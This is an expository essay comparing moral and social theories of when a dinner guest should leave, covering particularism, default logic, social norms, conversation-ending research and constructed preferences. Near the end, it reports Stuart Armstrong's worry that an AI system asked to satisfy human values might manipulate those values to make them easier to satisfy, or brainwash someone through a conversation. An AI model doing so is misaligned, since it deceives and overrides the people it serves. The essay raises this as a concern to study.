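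Dancy says that wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is no reason to do it. He adds that a cruel response is sometimes exactly the right one. A generalist could answer that helping a torturer isn't really considerate, or that it is considerate but the reason to do it is tiny compared with the reasons against. The first answer is risky. If an act counts as considerate only when it is good to do, the claim that considerateness always counts in an act's favour is true by definition and gives the guest no guidance. The second answer is harder to refute, because people who feel there is no reason at all to wipe the brow might be unable to tell no reason from a very weak one.

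Other philosophers think that only some reasons vary. Rebecca Stangl argues that a virtue such as mercy can make an act worse if it causes the agent to miss what justice aims at, whereas a vice always counts against an act. Garrett Cullity defends a "weak particularism" on which some kinds of fact vary as reasons and others never do. Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* points out that someone who holds this view has to argue for variation one kind of fact at a time, because they can't appeal to the claim that all reasons vary.

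### Predictability and trust

Hooker thinks particularism would be bad for people even if it were true. People who cooperate have to rely on one another, and he argues that someone who follows shared principles is easier to predict than someone who decides each case from scratch. If all a host knows about a guest is that the guest might give no weight to a promise to clear up, the host would be wise to get help from somebody else.

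Dancy replies that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. We predict what our friends will do without knowing their principles, if they have any. But Hooker only needs to show that a person with no rules is less predictable than one who has absorbed a few, which is plausible. Ridge and McKeever, who side with Hooker, also see a difficulty for him. Generalists answer holism by allowing that principles have exceptions and need judgement to apply, but this makes the principles less useful for predicting what people will do. Ridge and McKeever suggest looking at research in other fields that compares rules with expert judgement, much of which finds that rules do better. That research is only indirect evidence about promises, because the experts were trying to be accurate, while a tired guest deciding whether to keep a promise may be influenced by wanting to go home.

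Special pleading is also likely when a guest wants to get home, because he can always find some difference between this evening and the ones on which people ought to stay. Generalists recommend adopting a rule beforehand, when nothing is at stake. Dancy recommends looking again, as hard as one can, at whether one's own case is really so different. He admits that this can fail but says appeals to principle can fail too. Particularists also worry about the opposite fault, which is refusing to do what the facts plainly require because it would be inconsistent with an earlier decision.

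A rule can be a useful guide without explaining what makes an act right. "Leave when the first couple leaves" may keep a guest out of trouble, though nobody thinks courtesy consists of leaving when couples do. Someone who denies that any principle explains rightness could still follow such rules. Ridge and McKeever say that, as far as they know, nobody has taken that position.

### Learning from a finite number of cases

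Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), argue that particularism can't explain how anyone learns moral words. A child hears adults call a finite number of acts right or wrong, and can later apply the words to any number of new ones. If right acts had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, the child couldn't learn from the examples how to judge new acts. Since children do learn, there must be a pattern, and a statement of the pattern would be a principle.

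Dancy answers partly by comparing moral knowledge with knowledge of the word "and". Competent speakers understand it in "two and two make four", in "the smoke rose higher and higher", and in "And what do you think you are doing?" He denies that these uses share a core meaning. Instead, he thinks speakers know a range of contributions that the word can make, which prepares them for new ones. Similarly, people learn from earlier cases what to look out for. A guest who has learned that a yawn mattered at one dinner knows that it might matter at the next, and should check whether it does.

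There are simpler reasons to doubt that the pattern has to be a principle. Everyone agrees that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way, so in theory there is a list that pairs every possible situation with a verdict. Neither side calls that list a principle, because it would be endless and explain nothing. Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore need a pattern short enough to learn, and they need further claims about meaning or knowledge to get it. Ridge and McKeever, who might be expected to welcome the argument, suspect that it relies on the assumption that moral words can be defined in non-moral terms, which no particularist would grant.

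McKeever and Ridge's own argument is more modest. They think that people could not know what to do across a wide range of new situations unless a finite number of facts could be reasons, and a finite number of enablers and disablers affected those reasons in regular ways. They also point out that speakers can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar has rules, so the experience of judging without principles doesn't show that there are none. Schroeder, who reviewed the dispute in *A Matter of Principle* (2007), objects that people gain knowledge in other areas without principles, and that McKeever and Ridge assume more practical wisdom than anyone needs to have. A person who has been to fifty dinners may know when to leave the next one but have no idea when to leave a wake. Such a person needs only a pattern that covers dinners.

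### Horty's default logic

The philosopher and logician John Horty has shown how a finite set of rules can produce reasons that vary with context. In *Reasons as Defaults*, he treats a reason as the premise of a default, which is a rule of the form "if *X*, then conclude *Y*, unless something prevents it". One default defeats another if both apply, they support opposite conclusions, and the first has higher priority. A default can also exclude another from consideration. Horty applies this system to Dancy's argument from holism to particularism.

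The dinner needs only three defaults:

- *d*₁: if the guest is tired, leave.
- *d*₂: if the guest of honour is present, stay.
- *d*₃: if the host has dismissed the company, exclude *d*₂.

Let *d*₂ have higher priority than *d*₁. The verdict then changes as each fact comes in.

| Facts so far | What counts as a reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None |
| The guest is tired | Tiredness, for leaving | Leave |
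| The guest of honour is also present | Tiredness, for leaving; the guest of honour's presence, for staying | Stay, because *d*₂ defeats *d*₁ |
| The host has also dismissed the company | Tiredness, for leaving; the dismissal, for excluding *d*₂ | Leave, because *d*₃ excludes *d*₂ |

In the third row the guest's tiredness is outweighed, but it is still a reason to leave, and it decides the matter again once the opposing reason is gone. In the last row the guest of honour is still there, but their presence is no longer a reason to stay. Dancy makes the same point about the borrowed book. The system doesn't reach its last verdict by finding a stronger reason to leave, since *d*₃ gives no reason to leave. If the guest weren't tired, the system would reach no verdict after the dismissal, and a fuller version would need another default on which a dismissed guest should leave.

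A fourth default might in turn exclude *d*₃ if the host was joking. Then *d*₂ applies again and defeats *d*₁, so the guest should stay. Horty also lets defaults set the priorities, so a late hour could rank tiredness above the guest of honour, much as Post said custom had come to allow by 1922. Intensifiers and attenuators could work this way.

These few rules are general and the reasons they produce are holistic, so holism doesn't make principles impossible. But the system doesn't show that a finite list of rules would cover every dinner, let alone the rest of life. Someone also has to supply the defaults and their priorities, and Dancy could say that doing so requires the judgement that the rules were meant to replace.

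### When the speaker's situation matters

According to holism, reasons depend on the situation of the person who acts. Some philosophers hold a different view, contextualism, on which the meaning of words such as "good" and "right" depends on the situation of the person who is speaking. One can accept either view without the other. Suppose a guest leaves at ten. The next day one friend, who had expected her to go at nine, says that it was good of her to stay. Another, who had hoped she would help to clear up at eleven, says that it wasn't. Contextualists think that both remarks can be true, even though they are about the same evening.

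Alastair Norcross defends this view in *Morality by Degrees* (2020), which Sinnott-Armstrong examines in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory* (2025). Norcross imagines someone who repeatedly enters a burning building and rescues nine people, then stops, burned and exhausted, when she could with difficulty have saved a tenth. It seems wrong to deny that her act was good, but also odd to simply call it good when she left someone to die. Norcross proposes that an act is good if it is better than the appropriate alternative, and right if it is at least as good as that alternative. The conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. The rescue was good if people are comparing it with saving eight or fewer, but not if they are comparing it with saving all ten.

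Sinnott-Armstrong asks how a conversation could determine which alternatives are appropriate. A person may act on Monday, a speaker may comment on Tuesday, and an audience may hear a recording on Wednesday, each with different alternatives in mind. If only the speaker's situation matters, a speaker who can't think of anything better can truly call the act good, even if the person who acted knew of something better and rejected it out of selfishness. If an alternative becomes appropriate when somebody mentions it, a defence lawyer could argue that his client did a good deed by killing only three people when he could have killed five. Appealing to what people usually do also fails, because most people may be lazy or selfish.

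He recommends contrastivism, which evaluates an act against a stated alternative without requiring anyone to decide which alternative is appropriate. It was good to save nine people instead of eight, and bad to save nine instead of ten. Both statements are true whoever makes them. The guest's friends could likewise agree that leaving at ten was better than leaving at nine and worse than staying until eleven to help. According to contrastivism, they then have nothing further to settle if they keep arguing about whether leaving at ten was good without saying compared with what. The guest herself had to choose from all the times she could have left. From enough of these comparisons she could work out which time was best, but not whether a time short of the best would have been good enough.

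## The view that local norms come first

A dinner guest who wonders whether it is late enough to leave can look at what everyone else is doing. According to the third view, people settle most such questions in roughly this way. They ask what is appropriate for someone like them in a place like this, and use the group's customs to find the answer. Their personal values also come partly from group customs. Someone may love to linger over coffee because they grew up in a house where everybody did.

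Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) give the fullest recent statement of this view in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind and want AI systems to behave suitably in different settings, but their paper is mostly about people.

### What appropriate behaviour is like

Leibo and colleagues start from five features that they think any account of appropriateness has to explain. First, appropriateness depends on context, including the situation, people's roles and the wider culture. A man may joke at his own father's expense, for example, but a friend who agrees too heartily has overstepped. Second, it is arbitrary, in the sense that a group could have settled on a different standard. People can still care about it intensely, and religious dissenters have accepted persecution over whether to make the sign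 of the cross with two fingers or three. Third, people usually behave appropriately without thinking. Fourth, standards can change quickly. Fifth, people approve when others meet the standards and disapprove when they don't, which Leibo and colleagues call sanctioning.

They borrow an example about hospitality from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha is stranded overnight in Dallas and phones Kim, a friend from college, who invites her to stay. If Kim had hesitated even slightly, Martha would have said she was exhausted and gone to a hotel. When Martha looks for something to read in bed, she skips the volumes labelled "Journal" without a thought and takes some dull short stories. In the morning, though, she helps herself to whatever is in the fridge. If she had been stranded in Tokyo, where a former exchange student called Kisho lives, she would have been much slower to phone, because she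 wouldn't know whether an unexpected call was polite or whether Kisho would feel obliged to entertain her.

Someone who thinks values stay fixed can explain the difference between Dallas and Tokyo, since Martha would like to see both friends but knows less about how Kisho would react. The journals are a better example for the norm view. Martha doesn't appear to weigh her curiosity against Kim's privacy, because reading the journals never occurs to her.

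### Three questions in place of weights

Leibo and colleagues take their model of decisions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. In this model, people act as if they had answered three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. At the dinner, a guest might answer that this is a weeknight meal with dessert still to come, that they are a junior colleague there for the first time, and that a junior colleague stays for dessert and leaves when the senior people do. Most of the eight variants of the dinner change the first answer. The variants in which the guest has promised to clear up or the host is grieving also change the second, because the guest is now a helper or the host's only friend.

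They explain how a person gets from the first two answers to the third by modelling the brain as containing something like a large language model, a program that continues a text from what came before. The guest's memories and the scene in front of the guest are the beginning of the text, and the next action is its continuation. They don't claim that people actually ask themselves the three questions. Information that a person has recalled often enough becomes part of the network and affects behaviour without being recalled, so a practised guest doesn't have to decide what to do.

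This model contains no number for how much the guest wants rest or minds hurting the host. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, and that a theory based on rewards could explain the same facts. They prefer their own theory because it is simpler, since it can explain what someone does without guessing at a reward function. But it looks less simple once one counts the network, which must already have learned nearly everything the guest knows about dinners. Such a network could also produce any behaviour at all, so one has to specify the guest's memories and role before looking at when the guest left.

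### Conventions and sanctions

A convention, as Leibo and colleagues define it, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. English speakers answer the phone with "hello" because other English speakers do. To make this exact, let *m* be a person's memories, *a* the usual act and *a*′ some other act. Let *m*′ be the same memories with every record of people doing *a* changed to a record of their doing *a*′. In the simplest version, the person is sensitive to convention if

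*P*(*a* given *m*′) < *P*(*a* given *m*) and *P*(*a* given *m*′) < *P*(*a*′ given *m*′).

A person is following a convention if changing the precedents she remembers would make her less likely to do the old thing, and more likely to do the new thing than the old one. Suppose a guest always stays for coffee. If she would leave before coffee if she remembered everyone else doing so, she was following a convention. If she would stay anyway, she probably likes coffee.

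A norm also involves sanctions, meaning words or actions that convey approval or disapproval. Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative when people across much of a society encourage it, or discourage the alternative, and do so because others do. The disapproval needn't reach the offender. A couple who complain on the drive home about the man who left before dessert are teaching each other when to leave. Conventions and norms often coincide, as with driving on the correct side of the road, but not always. People praise skilful woodworking, but woodworkers also do it well because they want the chair to stand up.

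No individual can change a general norm alone. In an experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, a group switched to a minority's convention once the minority made up about a quarter of the group. But among friends and family, standards come from the particular history of the people involved, and one person's conduct can alter them. This may explain why a guest leaves a colleague's dinner but stays at a friend's, even when leaving would hurt both hosts equally. The general norm applies to the colleague's dinner, while the two friends have developed their own custom of staying late over the years. As with deeper values, though, evidence of such a custom has to come from other evenings.

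### Where preferences come from

Many economic models take people's preferences as given and predict their behavior from them. Leibo and colleagues want to explain the preferences too, and they think that preferences often come from conduct. They quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that people approve of monogamy mainly because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. In their own example, someone who remembers many happy evenings of sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music, and few of electronic dance music, concludes that they are the kind of person who prefers the folk music, and chooses it next time.

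Someone might belong to one group that forbids alcohol and another that meets to drink whisky. The first group has no opinion about brands of scotch, while the second favours the smoky ones. The person follows one group's standards in some settings and the other's elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues see no way to combine the two groups' influences into a single scale of value that applies in every context, but the fixed-weight model of the dinner requires one.

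One objection is that values are free parameters. On this view, being rational means pursuing one's aims well, whatever they are, and rationality places no limits on what people want. Different people want different things, and a theory of norms has nothing to explain. Leibo and colleagues reject this starting point, arguing that if exposure, praise and blame change what people want, a model that takes wants as inputs leaves out the process that produced them. This is a good reply about explanation, but it doesn't refute the claim about rationality. Social influences may fully explain a taste for lingering over coffee, and that taste may still be as rational as a taste for going home.

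Society is also unlikely to supply everything. Some people are short-tempered from birth. Biology probably also affects which customs people absorb, since a hunter can watch deer for years without taking up their habits. Leibo and colleagues accept that some influences aren't social, such as the pain of touching a hot coal, but they think social causes account for the vast majority of behaviour. At the dinner, the guest's tiredness does not have a social cause, though the group can teach the guest whether it is an acceptable excuse for leaving.

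### Being the first to leave

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri says that a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is that they believe enough others follow it (an "empirical expectation"). The second is that they believe enough others expect them to follow it, and perhaps will punish them if they don't (a "normative expectation"). People follow the norm on a given occasion when both conditions hold.

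One example is the rule that nobody leaves before somebody else has. Joyce Eisenberg and Ellen Scolnic, the columnists who watch for other couples leaving, seem to have the right sort of preference. Once the first couple has left, the columnists no longer believe that everyone is staying, or that anyone expects them to stay. The departure changes their beliefs but not their preference. In the terms used earlier, the verdict varies while the rule that maps contexts to verdicts is stable.

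Bicchieri's definition also distinguishes following a norm from behavior that looks similar. A guest who would stay until the end even if everyone else had left and nobody minded is acting on a personal conviction or enjoying the party. A guest who watches the others only to find out whether the trains are still running isn't responding to what they expect. A researcher could tell these guests apart by changing one expectation at a time. For example, the host could announce that nobody needs to stay while all the other guests remain seated. In experiments on sharing money, some people pay to leave before the other person learns that there was anything to share, which gives some reason to think that expectations matter.

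A norm against leaving first can keep guests at a party even when all of them would like to go. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models, published in 1978, show how. Suppose each of five tired guests will leave once a certain number of the others have left, and the numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first guest leaves, then the second, and so on until the room is empty. If the first guest's number is 1 instead of 0, nobody will go first, so all five stay, even though the other four guests' numbers haven't changed. Someone comparing the two parties would probably conclude that the guests enjoyed the second one more, though both groups wanted to leave.

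The old rule that the guest of honour leaves first solves this problem by giving one person the job, but no one else can leave if that person won't. Emily Post reported in 1922 that the rule had loosened. People still knew it but, in Bicchieri's terms, no longer expected one another to follow it, so hardly anyone had to.

### Why arbitrary rules can be useful

It matters little who is supposed to leave first, as long as everyone agrees on who it is. Other rules of etiquette don't even solve this kind of problem, yet people enforce them. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield call these "silly rules", meaning rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare.

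In their model, people decide whether to stay in a group, and staying benefits them only if enough other members enforce the rules that matter. People can't see directly how many enforcers there are, so they learn by watching what happens when someone breaks a rule. Serious breaches may be rare, but silly rules give them more chances to see this. A group with enough enforcers can then recover more easily when its members lose confidence in it, and members of a group with too few find out sooner that they should leave.

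A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can work. A newcomer thinks a group is equally likely to be strict or lax. Strict groups react to 80% of breaches, and lax ones to 20%. If the newcomer sees someone use the wrong fork and get a frown, the odds that the group is strict rise from even to 4 to 1. After three such frowns, the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%, so the newcomer can be fairly confident that the group is strict without having seen a serious breach such as theft.

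*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), by Raphael Köster and colleagues, reports another benefit. In their simulation, agents foraged for berries, and one kind was poisonous but slow to do harm. The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when other agents punished those that ate them. They learned better still when a harmless berry was also taboo, because this gave them more practice at enforcing rules.

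Both results depend on the silly rules taking little effort, and the first also depends on frowns about forks being evidence that the group enforces more important rules. Some groups are fussy about cutlery and ignore bullying. A newcomer who relied on the frowns there would feel safe when they weren't. The models show how a rule that is useless in itself could help a group, but they aren't evidence that any particular rule of etiquette survived for this reason.

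### How people end conversations

Guests usually have to end a conversation before they can leave, and sociologists have studied in detail how people do this. In *Opening Up Closings* (1973), Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks worked from recordings of ordinary talk, many of them telephone calls, and noticed that conversations don't end on their own. Whenever one person finishes a turn, someone else may take the next, and if nobody does, the result is an awkward silence rather than an ending. The speakers therefore need a way to arrive together at a point where neither expects the other to go on.

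People end a conversation by exchanging goodbyes, but in most conversations an abrupt goodbye seems angry or hurried, so they prepare for it. One of them says "well" or "OK" or "so", often with a falling tone, and adds nothing. That person is passing up a chance to raise a new topic and giving the other person the same chance, in case they have been saving something. If the other person also says "OK", both have shown that they have nothing to add, and they can exchange goodbyes. If the other person brings up something new, the conversation continues and they have to prepare to end it again. Speakers can also give the other person's interests as the reason for stopping, as when a caller says "I'll let you go."

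A host can signal that the evening should end by saying "thank you so much for a lovely evening," and a guest can do so by saying "Well, it's getting late." The host can then agree by saying that the guest must have an early start, or invite the guest to stay by saying that there is still coffee. These steps fit the view that local norms come first well, because people perform them in order without having learned them as rules, and notice at once when somebody leaves one out. But the steps only settle how to finish once somebody has started, and don't settle when anyone should start.

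### Whether conversations end when people want

*Do conversations end when people want them to?* (2021), by Adam Mastroianni and colleagues, covered 932 conversations in two studies, according to *Pandora's Box* (2021), a column in a psychiatry journal. Participants in the first study talked with someone they knew intimately, and those in the second talked with a stranger. They said when they had wanted the conversation to end and guessed when their partner had wanted it to end. The conversations almost never ended when both people wanted, and rarely ended when even one of them did.

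In *Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor*, Juliana Schroeder (2021) describes two studies of when people want conversations to end. Participants in the first recalled their last in-person conversation, while those in the second had just had one in the laboratory. Across both studies, people reported that the conversation ended when they wanted only 15.6% of the time. Otherwise, the length they wanted differed from the actual length by nearly half the actual length, so a typical 40-minute conversation would have been almost 20 minutes too long or too short. Since the figure includes conversations that ended too soon as well as too late, it doesn't show that most people felt trapped.

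The 15.6% rate implies that at least about 69 in 100 conversations ended at a time neither person wanted. Those conversations involve 200 people, of whom about 31 would be satisfied with the timing. If each of the 31 was in a different conversation, that leaves 69 in which neither person was satisfied, and any overlap makes that number larger. This assumes that the rate is the same for both partners, which the first study can't confirm because it asked only one of them directly.

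Schroeder, a psychologist, is cautious about how to interpret a person's wish to end a conversation. The wish may pass, because boredom can quickly give way to interest. It may also be mistaken, if the person would have got more out of staying. A guest who wanted to leave at twenty past nine may have been delighted by the story the host told at half past. If many of the reported wishes were like this, ending a conversation at the wrong time is a less serious failure than it appears from the figures. Researchers could check by asking people repeatedly during a conversation, and again the next day, whether they were glad to have stayed.

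The findings could reflect norms, misreading or simple disagreement. Disagreement would explain why conversations so rarely ended when both people wanted, since two people who want different lengths can't both get their way. But it doesn't explain why so many ended when neither wanted, because a conversation could always stop when the first person wanted to leave. Mastroianni and colleagues describe the ending as a coordination problem, in which each person tries to judge what the other wants and does it badly. Norms may cause this misreading. If it is rude to say that you want to leave, people hide the wish, and their partners have little evidence of it.

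Fear of seeming rude and ignorance of what the other person wants probably both affect when conversations end, with politeness causing much of the ignorance. But the figures only cover what people wanted and when they stopped, not what they thought they were allowed to do. An experimenter could separate the two causes by telling some pairs exactly when each partner wanted to stop, while leaving them to say goodbye in the usual way. If they still talked for too long, ignorance couldn't be the reason. Other pairs could get no information but be able to end the conversation by secretly pressing a button. If their conversations still ended at the wrong times, that couldn't be explained by fear of seeming rude. Neither experiment would cover a whole dinner, where a guest who wants to leave has to judge what five other people want.

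### Criticising a norm from the inside

Bad norms are the hardest problem for the norm view. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that what is appropriate isn't always good. They mention slavery, which people once considered appropriate, and research showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for necessary but unrewarding work, to be asked to do it, and to agree. Similarly, in some circles the women clear the table after dinner while the men go on talking, and a woman who stays seated gets looks that a man wouldn't.

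Leibo and several of the same co-authors argue in their 2025 essay, *Societal and technological progress*, that people inside a practice can't easily tell which of its rules are important. They use the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thin morality, the general principles that many cultures might share, and thick morality, the detailed code of a particular community. Children learn both at once, and the same people punish breaches of either in the same ways, so the rule against stealing feels much like the rule about who clears the table. The essay's main image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a large quilt of many colours. On this account, courts, customs and habits of compromise hold societies together even when their members disagree about values.

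People who hold this view deny that it makes every practice acceptable. Better information can resolve some disagreements, and many societies condemn extreme acts such as war crimes. But they regard even those condemnations as human constructions that people defend because they make it possible to live together. That gives them a reason to condemn practices that lead to violence, but less reason to condemn a practice that keeps the peace because the people who lose by it have stopped complaining.

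A woman at the table still has several ways to object. She can appeal to another norm that the same people hold, such as taking turns. She can draw on standards from elsewhere in her life, such as an office where everyone washes their own cup. Leibo and colleagues note that demands for reform often come from people's sense of who they are, and that people with several identities may find it easier to consider more than one perspective. She can also find out whether anyone likes the custom. A norm can persist even though everyone privately dislikes it, because each person thinks they have too much to lose by saying so. It may then collapse quickly once a few people speak up. The five tired guests who are each unwilling to go first are a harmless example.

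All these methods depend on something the group already accepts or privately wants. If the other guests see no unfairness and are happy with the custom, the critic has nothing like this to appeal to, and it is hard to say what she means by calling the custom wrong. According to Leibo and colleagues, calling something moral asserts that the community approves of it and disapproves of the opposite. Taken literally, this means that the first person in a community to call an accepted practice wrong would be mistaken, however bad the practice was.

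Leibo and colleagues could reply that, in their account, moral talk mainly serves to encourage and discourage behaviour. The critic is then trying to change what the community approves of, and she may succeed. But a man who insists that the women should go on clearing is also trying to influence what the community approves of, and the theory gives no reason to favour her over him. Leibo and colleagues would probably accept this, since they don't believe in a neutral standpoint from which to judge. Anyone who thinks she is right, whatever the rest of the table comes to believe, needs a reason that doesn't depend on the group's approval, such as that she is as tired as the men.

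## The view that many values are undecided until a question is put

According to the fourth view, people often haven't decided what they want until something makes them decide. Suppose a guest's husband asks her at ten o'clock whether she is tired. She notices that she is, and wants to go home. If the host had offered coffee first, she would have thought about the conversation and wanted to stay. On this view, she had never settled how much an hour's company was worth compared with an hour's sleep, and either question would have led her to settle it. Someone who thinks values are fixed would say instead that one question would bring out what she really wanted and the other would distract her from it.

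The fourth view is that for many of the things people are asked about, there isn't yet a fact about what they value. This is different from being ignorant of one's own values, where the fact exists but the person doesn't know it, just as I might not know whether I left the oven on.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The view owes much to an experiment that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. They offered students pairs of bets like this one:

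- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average: 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 for the safe bet and 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 for the long shot. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

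These answers conflict. If a student would sell the safe bet for $4 but the long shot for no less than $5, the long shot should be worth more to her, yet she chose the safe bet. A common explanation is that people who are choosing think mainly about the chance of winning, while people who are naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to account for the chance of losing. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded that people often have no ready-made preference to report, so they construct one, using a method that depends on how they are asked.

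Experimenters like to use money because they can treat dollars as interchangeable. This makes it hard to argue that the students were comparing different goods on the two occasions. Someone who believes in fixed preferences can still say that the students preferred the safe bet all along and were bad at setting prices. The experiment shows that at least one of the two methods doesn't reliably reveal a settled preference, but it can't show that the students had no such preference.

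### Communist and American journalists

In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* (2017), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses a survey of Americans from around 1950. One question was whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, and another was whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union.

| | Allow communist journalists | Allow American journalists |
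|---|---|---|
| Communist question first | 36% | 66% |
| American question first | 73% | 90% |

Each person answered the questions in only one order, so the results don't show any individual changing their mind. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 37% of people would have answered the communist question differently in the other order.

The effect appeared again, though smaller, when researchers repeated the questions decades later. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, gives figures from an American experiment of the late 1970s or early 1980s. Based on his group sizes, about 57% would allow communist reporters when that question came first and 76% when it came second. The column headings in his table seem to be reversed, so these figures follow his text. The gap had fallen from 37 points to 19.

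One explanation, which doesn't require undecided values, is that the respondents valued fair treatment all along and the first question reminded them of it. People who have just demanded access for their own journalists may feel that they can't fairly refuse it to the other side, and people who have just refused it may accept being refused in return. Survey researchers call this the norm of evenhandedness. Stark, Silber and colleagues, in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (2020), looked for this kind of order effect among 25,640 respondents in the United States and 11 other countries. They found it wherever the conditions they thought necessary were met, and its strength varied with features of the national culture.

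Even so, the people who answered the communist question first hadn't applied the value of fairness to it, and the figures don't show how much weight they would have given it against their fear of communism. Researchers could find out by showing people both questions together and letting them revise their answers. If people who had started with different questions then agreed, that would suggest they already had a settled view that one of the orders had hidden. If they still disagreed, the order had probably helped to form their views.

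There is better evidence that people sometimes make up opinions on the spot. In *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, Kalton and Schuman (1982) describe two cases in which interviewers asked for views on proposed laws that few people, if any, could have heard of. About 30% gave an opinion. When the interviewers explicitly offered "no opinion" as an option, the figure fell to 10% or less. So most of those who gave an opinion would not have done so if they had been offered that option.

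Smith suspected that question order most affects people without fixed attitudes. In one experiment, people said how much confidence they had in major companies, either before or after responding to six gloomy statements about society, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. Among those who agreed with exactly three of the statements, responding to them first cut the share with a great deal of confidence from 33% to 10%. Among those who agreed with all six, the share fell only from 12% to 6%, and among those who agreed with none, it rose from 40% to about 52%. Smith thought that many people in the middle group had no considered position and had answered more or less at random. But he found little to confirm this. The middle group was no less educated than the others and no more likely to say "don't know" to other questions. Also, the share among those who agreed with all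 six had little room to fall, since it started at only 12%.

Kalton and Schuman report that researchers have often found no effect of question order, even with closely related questions. Sometimes the order changes what people take a question to mean. In one study, 34% of people said that driving standards in general had fallen, but only 27% said so if they had just answered a question about younger drivers. Some of the second group may have assumed that the general question was now about all other drivers, in which case they answered a different question and their opinion of drivers was the same.

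Kalton and Schuman also explain why experiments like these can't identify anyone's true opinion. A researcher can check someone's reported pay against a payslip. Opinions have no such record, so researchers can only compare the answers people give to different versions of a question. This can show that the answers differ, but usually not which are right.

### From undecided to manipulable

Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer to the journalist questions is the right one. He compares it to asking whether Argentina "really" won the 1986 World Cup, presumably because Diego Maradona scored a goal with his hand on the way to the final. A reader commented that the answer is straightforwardly yes. The reader has a point, but that is because football has officials whose decisions count, whereas no official decides what a person values.

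In Armstrong's view, some Americans were firmly committed to press freedom or to national security, but most were weakly committed to both, and the first question made one of them more prominent. He expects people's views to change most easily on the issues they have thought about least, which is also why they don't notice the inconsistency. A view that someone holds by accident can become part of their identity once others attack it. Values are even less settled on new issues. Hardly anyone now has an opinion on whether Richard the Lionheart neglected his feudal duties to the king of France, and people in Richard's time had none on medical lawsuits. When a new issue arises, people try to fit it into a moral framework they already have. Often several frameworks would fit, and mood or group loyalty can determine which one they use.

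Armstrong argues from this that values can be manipulated. If accidental facts determine what people come to value, then anyone powerful and intelligent enough to control those facts can control the values. He worries that an AI system tasked with satisfying human values could do so by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

The argument also needs the premise that a manipulator knows which facts will have which effects, because something can be undecided without anyone being able to control it, as with tomorrow's weather. Smith quotes several survey researchers who say that order effects are hard to predict and that no general theory explains when they will occur. But a manipulator may not need a theory. A pollster who wants a particular result can try both orders on a few hundred people and use the one that works. A host who has given many dinners may know that offering coffee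 at ten keeps people in their seats, without knowing why.

Armstrong also thinks nobody can make undecided values precise without making a value judgement. One of his examples is whether people reveal their true values when they are drunk. He answers by asking whether you want them to. Giving weight to drunken wishes is a choice, and people will probably make it when sober.

In *New circumstances, new values?* (2017), Armstrong considers a case in which a familiar judgement might stop applying. Nearly everyone thinks it is fine to have a pleasant ten-minute conversation with somebody who disagrees with them, and most people think it is wrong to brainwash others into total obedience. Armstrong asks what we should say if an AI system could brainwash someone through such a conversation. People's past behaviour suggests that they approve of these conversations, but it is hard to tell how much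 of that approval depends on what they expect a conversation to do.

In the comments on *New circumstances, new values?*, a reader objected that no value has changed in this example. The reader argued that people have always wanted to keep control of their own minds, so they approve of ordinary conversations, which don't threaten that control, and would disapprove of the AI system's conversation, which does. The fixed-value view explains the yawning host the same way, and the explanation works well here but less well for milder cases. People like it when a good argument changes their mind and hate the idea of being brainwashed, but much persuasion falls between these and involves charm, repetition and good timing. Someone who has never thought about how much charm is too much may have no settled preference for the objector to appeal to.

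### Leaving at ten and regretting it at eleven

Armstrong has also examined what it would mean to call a person's preferences inconsistent. Someone who always wants to be in a different city from the one they are in can seem irrational, but the pattern makes sense if they live in one city, work in another and spend weekends in a third. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether a person is inconsistent, and Armstrong thinks one also has to know their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about which preferences to have or act on. For example, his favourite film depends on his mood. He would like more control over his moods and might get rid of the worst ones, but wouldn't want to lose them all.

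Someone may want a certain amount of company each week, and so seek people out on some days and avoid them on others. Armstrong describes three ways to understand this wish. One can treat it as an error, on the grounds that a person either likes company or doesn't. One can accept it as a true preference about a weekly average. Or one can treat company as a means to something else, such as feeling connected to people.

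All three can apply to a guest who leaves a party at ten because she wants to go home, and at eleven lies in bed wishing she had stayed. If one of her wishes was an error, it may have been the first, because her tiredness would soon have passed, or just as easily the second, because she is imagining a better party than the one she left. If both wishes were true preferences, at ten she wanted to be at home and at eleven she wanted company, and neither wish needs correcting. If she wanted company in order to feel close to her friends, she could phone one of them at eleven and feel better.

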